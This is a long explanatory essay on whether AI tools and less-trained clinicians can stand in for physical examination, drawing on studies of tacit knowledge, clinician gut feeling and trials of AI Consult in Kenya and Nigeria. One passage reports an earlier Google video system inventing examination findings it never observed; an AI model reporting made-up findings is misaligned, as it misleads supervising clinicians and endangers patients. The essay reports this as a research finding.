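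Medical training does not guarantee skill in physical examination. *FAMULATUR PLUS*, a German study of how medical students learn to examine patients, cites research in which only 37% of the physicians tested detected a narrowed mitral valve by listening to the heart.

The best evidence on clinical officers is more encouraging. In *Examining Agreement between Clinicians when Assessing Sick Children*, Wagai, Senga and colleagues (2009) showed 20 international experts 104 short videos of children in Kenyan hospitals. Each video had one question about a clinical sign, such as whether the child's eyes were sunken or the chest drew inwards with each breath. The researchers then showed about 150 Kenyan health workers 20 videos on which the experts had nearly all agreed and 11 on which they had not.

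On the clear videos, qualified clinical officers recognized 95% of the signs that were present, the same as senior paediatricians. The officers correctly judged signs to be absent 81% of the time, compared with 87% for the paediatricians, so they raised somewhat more false alarms. On the unclear videos, the health workers disagreed with one another, just as the experts had. More training might not have helped much with those videos, because the experts themselves hadn't agreed on what the right answers were.

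The videos tested only signs that a camera can record, not those a clinician feels by hand or hears through a stethoscope. The questions also named the sign to look for, so the health workers did not have to think of it themselves.

Missed signs make negative findings less reliable. Suppose a worker detects the invented chest sign in only half of the people who have it. Among the 200 patients, she hears it in 15 with pneumonia and 12 without. When she reports the sign, the chance of pneumonia is still 56%. Among the 173 patients in whom she reports no sign, however, 25 have pneumonia, or about 14%, which is twice the figure for a careful examiner. A model or a supervisor can therefore trust such a worker's positive findings much more than her negative ones, although most entries in an ordinary set of notes are negative.

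### Scans and blood tests instead

One objection is that tests have replaced much of the physical examination. According to ACEP Now, a magazine for American emergency physicians, emergency departments now use protocols for chest pain that include no physical findings. The magazine also cites studies in which an internal examination added very little for women bleeding in early pregnancy, and a rectal examination added nothing for injured patients. Tests are also easier for less-trained staff to learn. Rwanda's community health workers can confirm malaria with a rapid test after a few days of instruction, but nobody could teach them to confirm it by feeling for an enlarged spleen.

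*Physical examination in the care of medical inpatients*, a 2003 study in *The Lancet*, gives a rough idea of how far tests can replace a physical examination. A hospital physician reviewed the charts of 100 patients admitted under his care in one month, and a panel agreed that 26 of them had physical findings pivotal to their treatment. In seven of the 26, other tests would probably not have led to the discovery. In the other 19, a test might eventually have done so, although several of the 26 needed urgent surgery and could not have waited long.

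Defenders of physical examination reply that someone must suspect a disease before testing for it. In one of the stories that Verghese and colleagues collected, a patient with chest pain had an X-ray study of the coronary arteries, which involves threading a tube into them, before anyone noticed the shingles rash that explained the pain. The physicians in Hampton's study ordered about six tests per patient. The tests they called essential gave abnormal results 40% of the time, compared with 10% for those they called routine, which suggests that tests were more productive when the doctor had a reason for them.

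Scans can also be wrong or misread. McGee reports that in two studies of 185 dizzy patients, the three eye signs were better at excluding stroke than the first MRI scan. Verghese and McGee describe a patient with a paralysed eye muscle and a dilated pupil, which suggests that something is pressing on the nerve. The scan of the arteries looked normal, but because of the pupil the doctors asked the radiologist to look again, which revealed an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Doctors diagnose some diseases, including Parkinson's disease and many rashes, mainly by examination because no laboratory test or scan is conclusive.

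The reply is right that a test depends on someone suspecting something, but this is a weaker case for examination than its defenders want, because the suspicion can come from the history. For the woman with pain low on her right side, a late, light period is enough reason for a pregnancy test, which a model could suggest before anyone touched her. In the shingles case, lifting the patient's shirt revealed the rash more surely than any question about the pain could have. Tests can therefore replace examination fairly well when the history raises the right suspicion and the test is cheap and nearby. A rural clinic with no scanner can make that substitution less often.

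### A murmur in Nairobi

A case from Kenya shows how a model can prompt an examination. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, an NPR story from July 2026, describes a four-month-old boy who came to a clinic in Nairobi with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a registered clinical officer, thought he had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her screen with an alert to check his heart because his heart rate was raised. The alert came from AI Consult, which uses a language model to read clinicians' notes as they type. Researchers had tested the tool in a randomized trial at the same chain of clinics.

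Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred the boy to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect, started him on medication and may still send him for surgery. Njeri said she would have missed the problem on any other day.

Somebody had measured the boy's heart rate and entered it, and the model connected the number with a possible heart problem. Njeri then found the murmur, recognized it as abnormal, and knew that the boy needed a specialist. The model prevented an examination from being skipped, which was the most common failure in the stories Verghese and colleagues reported.

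One success does not show how often such alerts are worth following. Fever alone raises a baby's heart rate, so the same alert could easily appear for many children with healthy hearts. Njeri told NPR that she finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and rarely wrong. Even harmless alerts take up time when a clinician sees five or six patients an hour.

The case also depended on Njeri's training. The physicians in Verghese's collection could presumably have recognized most of the signs they missed if they had looked, and Njeri could recognize a murmur once she listened. A medical assistant could have measured the boy's pulse and received the same alert, but might not have noticed the murmur even with a stethoscope.

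## Perception that is hard to put into words

Njeri knew that the whoosh in the boy's chest was abnormal, but she might have struggled to explain how she knew. Healthy hearts make noises too, and the word "whoosh" would not be much help to someone who had never listened to one. Critics of medical AI often appeal to this kind of knowledge, but they tend to treat three limits as one, though each has a different remedy.

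Suppose a mother brings a feverish two-year-old girl to a village clinic. A model running on a distant computer cannot lift the girl's shirt to look for a rash, but a nurse can do it instead. The model also has no sense of touch, so it could not feel that her belly was hard even if someone held a phone against it. A sensor can sometimes replace a missing sense. An experienced doctor might glance at the girl, feel that something was badly wrong, and write only "fever, two days". A model could not read or learn from that impression in the doctor's note, though recordings may capture what nobody wrote down.

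### Polanyi on knowing without telling

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the best-known account of unstated knowledge. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist balances by making many small movements that she cannot list. She relies on them while attending to the road, and she wobbles if she attends to them instead. Polanyi thought doctors recognize disease in a similar way, relying on slight clues while attending to what the clues mean. One of his examples is percussion, or tapping on the body, which combines a trained movement with attention to small differences in sound and feel. He considered a textbook's list of symptoms useless until the student had learned to apply it at the bedside.

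Even a photograph can leave out the clues we need to recognize someone. Polanyi recalls that Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice and recognized the man only in a film of him walking.

One can argue from Polanyi that language models cannot recognize some illnesses as clinicians do. The argument has three premises: clinicians recognize these illnesses by clues they cannot state, they do not write down what they cannot state, and models learn only from writing.

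Doctors probably do notice things they cannot put into words, but that does not mean nobody else can. Polanyi describes experiments in which people received electric shocks after certain nonsense syllables. They came to expect the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. The experimenters knew which syllables they had used. A researcher may likewise be able to find a clue that a doctor cannot name and put it on a checklist.

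The strongest reply is to the last premise, because a neural network, the kind of program that underlies language models, can also learn from photographs or sound recordings labelled with what the patient turned out to have, without anyone stating the clues. *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* applies this method to sick people's faces. Polanyi's student learns in much the same way, working out for himself what the examples his teacher points out have in common. Some philosophers now use Polanyi's idea to describe the programs themselves. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) considers tacit knowledge as a possible explanation of what happens inside them.

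So the argument applies only to models trained on text alone, and only until someone collects the right recordings. Collecting them could take a long time for rare emergencies. In one Belgian study of sick children, about one in 185 had an infection serious enough for hospital. At that rate, recording 1,000 such cases would mean filming about 185,000 children.

### The Dreyfuses on trained response

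The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described how people move from following rules to acting without them. Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, starts with an instructor who breaks a task into features that a beginner can recognize out of context. Rwanda's community health workers, who follow written rules, are at this stage. With practice, people learn which features matter in which situation, and experts eventually see what to do without working it out. They still deliberate when they have time. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) describe a chess master who calculates a sequence of moves to reach positions that he then judges by intuition.

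On this view, expertise consists of responses to whole situations, which people learn by acting in such situations and living with the results. A program has no body to act with and nothing to lose if the patient dies. The brothers concluded that programs could not become experts and counted medicine among the skills that rules would never capture.

The brothers were arguing against programs such as DXplain, which apply knowledge that people have already written down. Neural networks have no written list of rules, and Schuering and Schmid point out in *What Can Computers Do Now?* that they can process images and text at a human level. The Boston emergency experiment is also hard to reconcile with the brothers' conclusion, because the model that outperformed two internists had never examined a patient. Either that kind of diagnosis does not require expertise in the brothers' sense, or a program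 can acquire that expertise without a body.

The argument is much stronger for manual skill. A model can explain how fast to turn a dizzy patient's head, but a worker has to practise the movement to learn it. She may not need a medical degree to do so. Rousse and Scapini raise a related worry, that AI may remove the junior jobs in which people develop the judgment needed to direct it.

### Collins on talking and doing

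Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among physicists studying gravitational waves, distinguishes two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work, while those with interactional expertise can only talk about it as insiders do. According to the essay *faking versus making*, Collins tested the idea on himself. He and a physicist each answered half a dozen emailed questions about gravitational waves, and a jury of other physicists could not tell which of the two was the sociologist.

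Collins (2004) argues in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* that a community's language depends on its members' bodies, but that an individual can learn it without such a body. Doctors would not speak of a "rigid abdomen" if none of them had hands. Someone who has never felt one can still learn what the phrase implies and when to worry about it, and presumably a model can too. Hubert Dreyfus objected that full understanding needs bodily engagement. A video system tested by Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* gives both views some support. While examining a patient's eye movements, it said "follow my finger", as a neurologist would, although it had no finger for the patient to follow.

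Collins does see a limit for language models, because people learn to talk like insiders through years of conversation with them, and much of that conversation is never published. This limit has little to do with lacking hands. *Large language models and scientific discourse*, by Collins and Thorne, gives the example of physicists deciding to ignore a paper from the fringe of their field. Someone reading the published literature would have trouble knowing that nobody takes the paper seriously. In a hospital, the staff may all know that a certain surgeon writes "mild tenderness" when he is worried, which won't be in any textbook.

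The gap is real, but models have narrowed it more than one might have expected. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, acknowledges "startling improvements in language handling". The proposal to pair models with less-trained staff fits his distinction fairly well, because the model only has to talk like an expert while a person does the examining. But that person may have neither kind of expertise, and may not know which of the model's confident statements to doubt.

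### Gut feelings about sick children

Doctors who see children sometimes report feeling that something is seriously wrong without being able to say why. If such feelings are accurate and nobody can explain them, a model that works from notes will miss something important.

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues tested this in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, a study of 3,890 children who saw a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders for an acute illness. At the end of each visit, before any test results came back, the doctor recorded a clinical impression of whether the illness was serious, based on the history and examination. The doctor also recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. The researchers then used hospital records to identify the 21 children admitted with a serious infection.

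The doctors had judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of these children later went to hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had had a gut feeling about two of the six (33%) and about 44 of the others (1.3%), a likelihood ratio of 25.5. A child's chance of serious infection was 0.2% overall, and about 4% if the doctor had the feeling. Few ordinary signs predict serious infection as well, but the ratio is based on just two infected children, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 82.

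Much of what lay behind the gut feeling can be put into words. One of the strongest influences was a parent's concern that this illness was unlike any the child had had. Convulsions, drowsiness, abnormal breathing and weight loss also made the feeling more likely, while fever made no difference. Together these features explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The rest may include perceptions that nobody can state, but it must also include chance and differences in how readily doctors worry.

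Senior doctors had fewer gut feelings than their junior colleagues, and those they had were no more accurate, although the Dreyfuses would presumably expect intuition to improve with practice. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that senior doctors had absorbed the same clues into their ordinary assessment.

### When the feeling misleads

A larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), found less support for intuition. It followed 8,394 children with coughs and other signs of respiratory infection. Clinicians had a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of them. In the next 30 days, 1.8% of the children who had prompted a gut feeling went into hospital, compared with 0.7% of the rest. The difference almost disappeared, and gut feeling added nothing detectable, once the researchers accounted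 for things a clinician could have written down, such as the child's age, wheezing, and whether the chest drew inwards with each breath.

Clinicians still acted on their gut feelings. They prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who gave them one and 26% of the others, and a large difference remained after adjustment for how ill the children were. Some of those prescriptions were probably unnecessary.

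The two studies partly measured different things. A gut feeling that clinicians have about one child in five is closer to ordinary concern than to the rare unease that the Belgian doctors reported. Turnbull and colleagues also looked at the 242 children whose illness the clinician had scored as mild despite a gut feeling. This resembles the Belgian definition, and they again found no link with admission, but there were so few admissions that they could easily have missed a link.

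In a hospital emergency department in Riga, clinicians' feeling reassured was more informative than their feeling alarmed. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 children with fever, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. A gut feeling of serious illness had a likelihood ratio of 4.9 among qualified paediatricians and 2.4 among trainees. Clinicians felt reassured about 38% of the children without a serious infection and only 4% of those with one. They sensed the illness in 23 of the children with a serious infection, and for 21 of these they had also recorded a standard warning sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing. Parental concern, which was prominent in Belgium, had almost no diagnostic value in Riga, perhaps because about two-thirds of the parents there expressed it.

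Results for adults vary just as much. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* describes a study of 840 emergency patients with chest pain or breathlessness, in which clinicians' overall impression predicted heart attacks and related conditions only slightly better than chance (0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt* reports a likelihood ratio of 29 for the same kind of judgment, but its doctors also considered the electrocardiogram and a blood test, whereas the first study excluded patients with clearly abnormal electrocardiograms. Impressions of infection seem to be more useful. In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, emergency physicians identified bacterial infections more accurately than standard blood markers did but were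 not very good at predicting who would die.

These studies give tacit perception a smaller role than its defenders often claim. Most of what alarms clinicians seems to be visible, and they can name it if asked. A form that asks a health worker whether the child is drowsy, and whether the parent has seen her like this before, would give a model much of what the Belgian doctors were responding to, though not all of it. *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations* notes that experienced clinicians take in skin colour, posture, voice and even smell within seconds of meeting a patient. A less experienced worker may not notice anything worth recording in the same patient.

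### Examination by video

A model that can see and hear the patient does not depend on the worker to describe her. The main trial in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* tested a video version of AMIE on 100 cases played by actors. One part of the system talks to the patient, another plans the consultation, and a third keeps a list of physical signs from the video and audio. Ten primary care physicians saw the same cases by video, with their own cameras off so that, like the system, they could not be seen.

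AMIE scored 74% on perception and examination, compared with 47% for the physicians. The physicians often asked about a symptom when they could have asked the patient to demonstrate it, probably because they normally do examinations in person, so the gap does not show that AMIE is better at perceiving signs. AMIE guided patients through the movements step by step and took no longer overall. It also made mistakes, and once failed to notice that a patient had shown the left knee instead of the right.

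A text-only version of AMIE was about as accurate at diagnosis as the video version. Video might well matter more in a real clinic, because the test cases were not designed to need more than text, and they left out children, skin disease and anything else the patient actors could not portray.

Google also tested the system on short clips of particular signs, with another model grading the answers. The system scored 88% on behaviour that shows pain, 29% on mood and facial expression, 24% on tremor, and 3% on nystagmus, a flickering movement of the eyes. Doctors check for nystagmus when deciding whether a dizzy patient has had a stroke. A camera only partly makes up for the model not being in the room if the model cannot recognise such signs.

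An earlier Google system did worse than physicians when Shah and colleagues tested it on 20 cases, with junior doctors playing the patients. It scored 51% on physical examination, compared with 73% for physicians and 18% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. The physicians were hospital internists at two academic centres, and the cases had been chosen because visible or audible signs mattered, which may explain why these physicians did so much better than those in the AMIE trial. The earlier system still had some impressive successes. It told one patient to press below her ribs on the right while breathing in, and recognized from the way her breath caught that her gallbladder was probably the problem.

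It also reported findings that nobody had made, in some consultations describing what a stethoscope would have revealed when no one had used one. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion", because the system filled in whatever would fit the likely diagnosis. An invented finding is worse than a missing one, since a supervising physician who reads "chest clear" has no reason to ask for another examination. The researchers recommend that such systems label every finding as observed, reported by the patient, or inferred. A supervisor could then at least see which findings to check.

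### Borrowed senses

Some devices let health workers perceive things that no clinician can perceive unaided. An ultrasound scan shows the heart moving inside the chest, but getting a clear picture normally takes a highly trained operator, who has to find the right spot between the ribs and hold the probe at the right angle. Newer software compares the live image with the required view, guides the user in moving the probe, and saves the picture when it is good enough.

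*A machine learning algorithm supports ultrasound-naïve novices* describes a test with 19 medical students in their first month of study. They had 2.5 hours of online teaching, and ten of them also had two hours of practice. They took 2.5 to 4 minutes to obtain each view of the heart, longer than an expert took. The software then estimated what share of its blood the heart pumped out with each beat.

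*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Amyloidosis* describes a trial in which eight nurses who had never used ultrasound scanned patients' hearts by following turn-by-turn instructions from software. After brief training, they obtained images good enough for a limited diagnosis, according to the review *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) asked nurses new to ultrasound at two medical centres to obtain ten different views of the heart. Similar software can estimate the age of a pregnancy from simple sweeps of a probe across the abdomen, and the person holding the probe does not need to understand the picture.

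This challenges Polanyi's account of tacit skill. Handling an ultrasound probe is as much a tacit skill as tapping a chest, yet software has turned a useful part of it into instructions that a nurse can follow. The software works by assessing the result of each movement, so no one had to explain what an expert's hand does. However, these trials measured image quality, and good images do not guarantee that patients do better. Someone also has to decide that a scan is worth doing.

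Robots might eventually replace the person holding the ultrasound probe. Specialists can already steer a robotic arm to scan a patient in another town, and research groups have built arms that scan on their own. These arms can measure how hard they press, which gives them a crude sense of touch. But they do one planned task on a patient who lies still, and they are far from being able to examine a crying toddler.

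| Substitute | Absence | Missing senses | Unstated perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker who types notes | Removed | Replaced by the worker's own, if she can describe what she finds | Remains |
| Video | Partly removed | Supplies sight and hearing | Partly removed, if the model has learned from recordings |
| Guided ultrasound | Remains, since someone holds the probe | Adds a view inside the body | Partly removed, for handling the probe |
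| Robotic arm | Removed for one task | Adds a measure of pressure | Mostly remains |

Even the best combination still needs a person in the room. The video systems cannot feel a spleen, test for rigidity deep in the abdomen, or smell a patient. The feverish girl needs someone to undress her and press on her belly while watching her face. That person can learn the movements fairly quickly, but needs to have felt many soft bellies to be sure that this one is hard.

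## Less-trained clinicians who work with a model

In much of the world, clinicians who are not physicians already examine sick children. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, as Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues note in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Clinics there relied on this kind of task shifting long before language models existed.

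### Task shifting without a language model

Less-trained clinicians who follow written rules or software have a fairly good record on narrow tasks. Rwanda's community health workers treat malaria by following written rules. In rural Lesotho, community health workers have given patients first-line drugs for type 2 diabetes, guided by a digital tool that does not use a language model. According to *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho*, their patients were more likely to start and stay in care than patients who had to go to a clinic. Their patients' blood sugar also tended to be lower, though the trial was too small to be sure. Penda Health, the chain of Nairobi clinics where Vyonne Njeri found the infant's heart murmur, built decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records in 2019. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025)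 report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, although Penda was making other improvements at the same time.

Shorter training still leads to worse care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) cites a large randomized trial in Nigeria in which adding one physician to a public clinic significantly improved both the quality of care and patients' health. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Many of those patients presumably saw someone who did not know what to do next, and Penda's decision trees covered too few conditions to help with most such cases.

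### Autor's case and the usual objection

David Autor argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024) that AI can help workers with the necessary basic training make decisions now reserved for experts. If he is right, task shifting could go much further. Physicians are scarce and expensive partly because it takes so long to learn to make such decisions. If a model can supply some of that expertise for a few cents per patient, a worker with three years of training can do more valuable work, and patients can get care they could not otherwise afford. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Autor co-directs, adds that this depends on investing in tools that support workers instead of replacing them.

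The usual objection is that people who cannot judge a model's advice cannot use it safely, as the Oxford trial of chatbots suggested.

This is a serious problem, but it doesn't by itself defeat Autor's case. Suppose that, in 100 visits, a worker would choose the right treatment 70 times and the model 90 times. If she always follows the model, she is right 90 times without using her own judgment. If she follows it in half the visits, chosen at random, she is right about 80 times. She needs judgment only to do better than 90. The danger is in the ten visits where the model is wrong, especially if its mistakes are worse than hers would have been.

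In practice, clinicians don't always choose well which of a model's suggestions to follow. In 2024, Penda's clinical officers could press a button in the patient's record to get advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations. The reviewers considered the model's advice potentially harmful in 115 consultations (7.8%), and officers fully or partly adopted that advice in 67 of them (58%). Officers acted on only 22% of the advice that would have made a risky plan safer.

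Those two percentages describe different kinds of choice, so they support the objection less than they seem to. When the researchers re-examined the cases in which reviewers had seen a major danger, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a mistaken treatment the officer had already written down. An officer can accept such an endorsement without changing her plan, whereas following good advice usually means doing something new. The figures may therefore reflect reluctance to change a plan more than a preference for bad advice. On follow-up, the researchers found no patients whom the model's advice had harmed.

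### How AI Consult works

Penda rebuilt the tool, AI Consult, in January 2025 because many officers weren't pressing the button. The new version runs automatically. When an officer types, for example, that a child has a cough and fever and then moves to the next box on the screen, the software sends GPT-4o everything in the record so far except the child's name. It adds instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarize Kenyan guidelines and give examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

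Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may open or ignore. Red is for dangerous problems, such as missing vital signs, and brings up a message that the officer must acknowledge before going on, though she can still leave her plan unchanged. The same check runs after each main step of the visit, from the patient's complaint to the tests, diagnosis and medication.

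Details of the design made a large difference. Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised red alerts for so many missing details in the patient's history that Penda had to relax the standard, because officers start to ignore alerts when they see too many.

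### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied the new version between January and April 2025, when Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of its officers. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, read the notes of 5,666 visits and looked for clinically important errors. The table covers the main part of the study, after a month in which officers got used to the tool. The error rates in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions.

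| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These gains are useful, but by the panel's standard about half the visits still contained a treatment error. The officers also seemed to learn from the tool. Among those who had the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of any step came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it hardly changed among the others.

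The gains depended on coaching. In the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as officers without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. They made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Penda then appointed colleagues at each clinic to coach the officers and showed each officer how they ranked against the rest. By the end, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in about 20% of visits, compared with 40% for those without it. They also spent longer on each patient, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

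The panel judged the notes without seeing the patients. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The physicians also disagreed a good deal about whether a visit contained an error, with kappa values between 0.22 and 0.29. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis.

In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not answer the call. Two patients whose cases Penda reviewed for safety had died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose officer did not have the tool. Its alerts, which were hidden from the officer, had recommended closer checks of the heart and lungs. The other was a baby with low blood oxygen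 whose officer did have the tool. It had repeatedly recommended oxygen, but this was early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear properly, and nobody knows whether the officer saw the alerts.

### The randomized trial

Agweyu and colleagues tested whether patients also did better when clinicians used AI Consult, in a Gates Foundation-funded trial at all 16 of Penda's clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it. They assigned officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the tool during one visit would probably remember it in the next.

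The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and Kenyan family physicians then decided which of the reported problems counted as treatment failures. Neither group knew which officers had the tool. A treatment failure could be a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned trip to a hospital, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

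Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, and it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

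### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw percentages slightly favour the officers without the tool, while the adjusted result favours those with it. The most likely reason is that the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If clinics like Zimmerman had more treatment failures for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as sicker patients, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was.

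A made-up example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic but looks worse overall, because most of the patients who got it were at the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis in the real trial largely compares patients within the same clinic, which removes the distortion. It also accounts for differences between officers, so one busy officer with many failures cannot dominate the total.

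Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, so this account is probable but unproven. The adjusted figure is the better guide because it compares more similar patients. Still, there were only 196 treatment failures, and a result that changes direction with adjustment is weak evidence of either benefit or harm. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool in 14 of the 16, but that agreement counts for less because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of them all.

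### Better plans, much the same prescriptions

The family physicians also reviewed the notes of 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. This agrees with the findings of Korom and colleagues. OpenAI had no part in the analysis this time, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool.

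More specific checks found little change. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, and officers without it did so in 5.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Few patients received malaria drugs, and about a fifth of those prescriptions in each group lacked a positive test. Some of these groups were small, so the checks could have missed a moderate improvement. But if treatment plans had become much better in general, at least some of these measures would probably have improved clearly.

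Costs were more encouraging. Officers with the tool spent about 15 US cents less per patient on antibiotics, perhaps because they chose cheaper ones, while the model cost about 4 cents per patient to run. The 4 cents does not include the cost of building the software or training the staff.

### What officers did with red alerts

The reviewers also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

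These figures suggest that the officers' main problem was making too little use of good advice. The reviewers found 716 responses unjustified, but they rated all but 82 of the 1,000 pieces of advice as safe, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to advice they considered safe and appropriate. An officer may have had good reasons that did not appear in the notes, for example that the patient could not pay for a test, but such reasons are unlikely to explain most of these responses.

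Officers may also have engaged with the tool less than in the earlier study. Penda coached and ranked them in that study, but the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so officers with the tool no longer spent several extra minutes on each patient. Many officers had used earlier versions, and the control group may already have learned some of the tool's advice.

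### Why two weeks might not be long enough

Even if clinicians made better decisions, patients' outcomes after 14 days could look almost the same. In the earlier study, the panel found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet treatment failed in only about 2% of the trial's patients, so most such errors cannot have led to a failure that the trial would count. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care have illnesses that get better by themselves. For example, a child with a cold recovers whether or not the officer prescribes a useless antibiotic.

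Other errors cause harm later or to other people. Untreated high blood pressure may lead to a stroke ten years later, and needless antibiotics help bacteria become resistant. Hospital admissions and deaths matter most, but there were only 14 among the analysed patients with the tool and 17 among those without. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such rare events.

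Poor treatment can even improve some outcome measures. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate drugs later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic and don't get one may go to another clinic. The same disappointment might partly explain return visits for the same symptoms, which could count as treatment failures in the trial.

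Alternatively, the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. Reviewers who read only the notes would have trouble distinguishing better care from better documentation, and a Nigerian experiment suggests that the difference matters.

### A second opinion from physicians who saw the patient

Abaluck and colleagues tested a similar tool at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, in the first half of 2025. They studied 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and often serve as the main clinician in rural clinics. Each patient first saw one of these workers, who wrote a treatment plan, read a language model's comments on it and then wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient independently, and later graded both of the worker's plans without being told which had come first. Nobody acted on the worker's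 plans, so the experiment put no patient at risk.

The workers said the tool had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients after using it. But the physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and revision lowered that figure by only about one percentage point, a change that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans missing a drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, while the number of useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

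Laboratory results confirmed that the changes had mixed value. The researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, regardless of what the worker or physician had ordered. The model led workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money. It also led them to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, but only one of each was positive.

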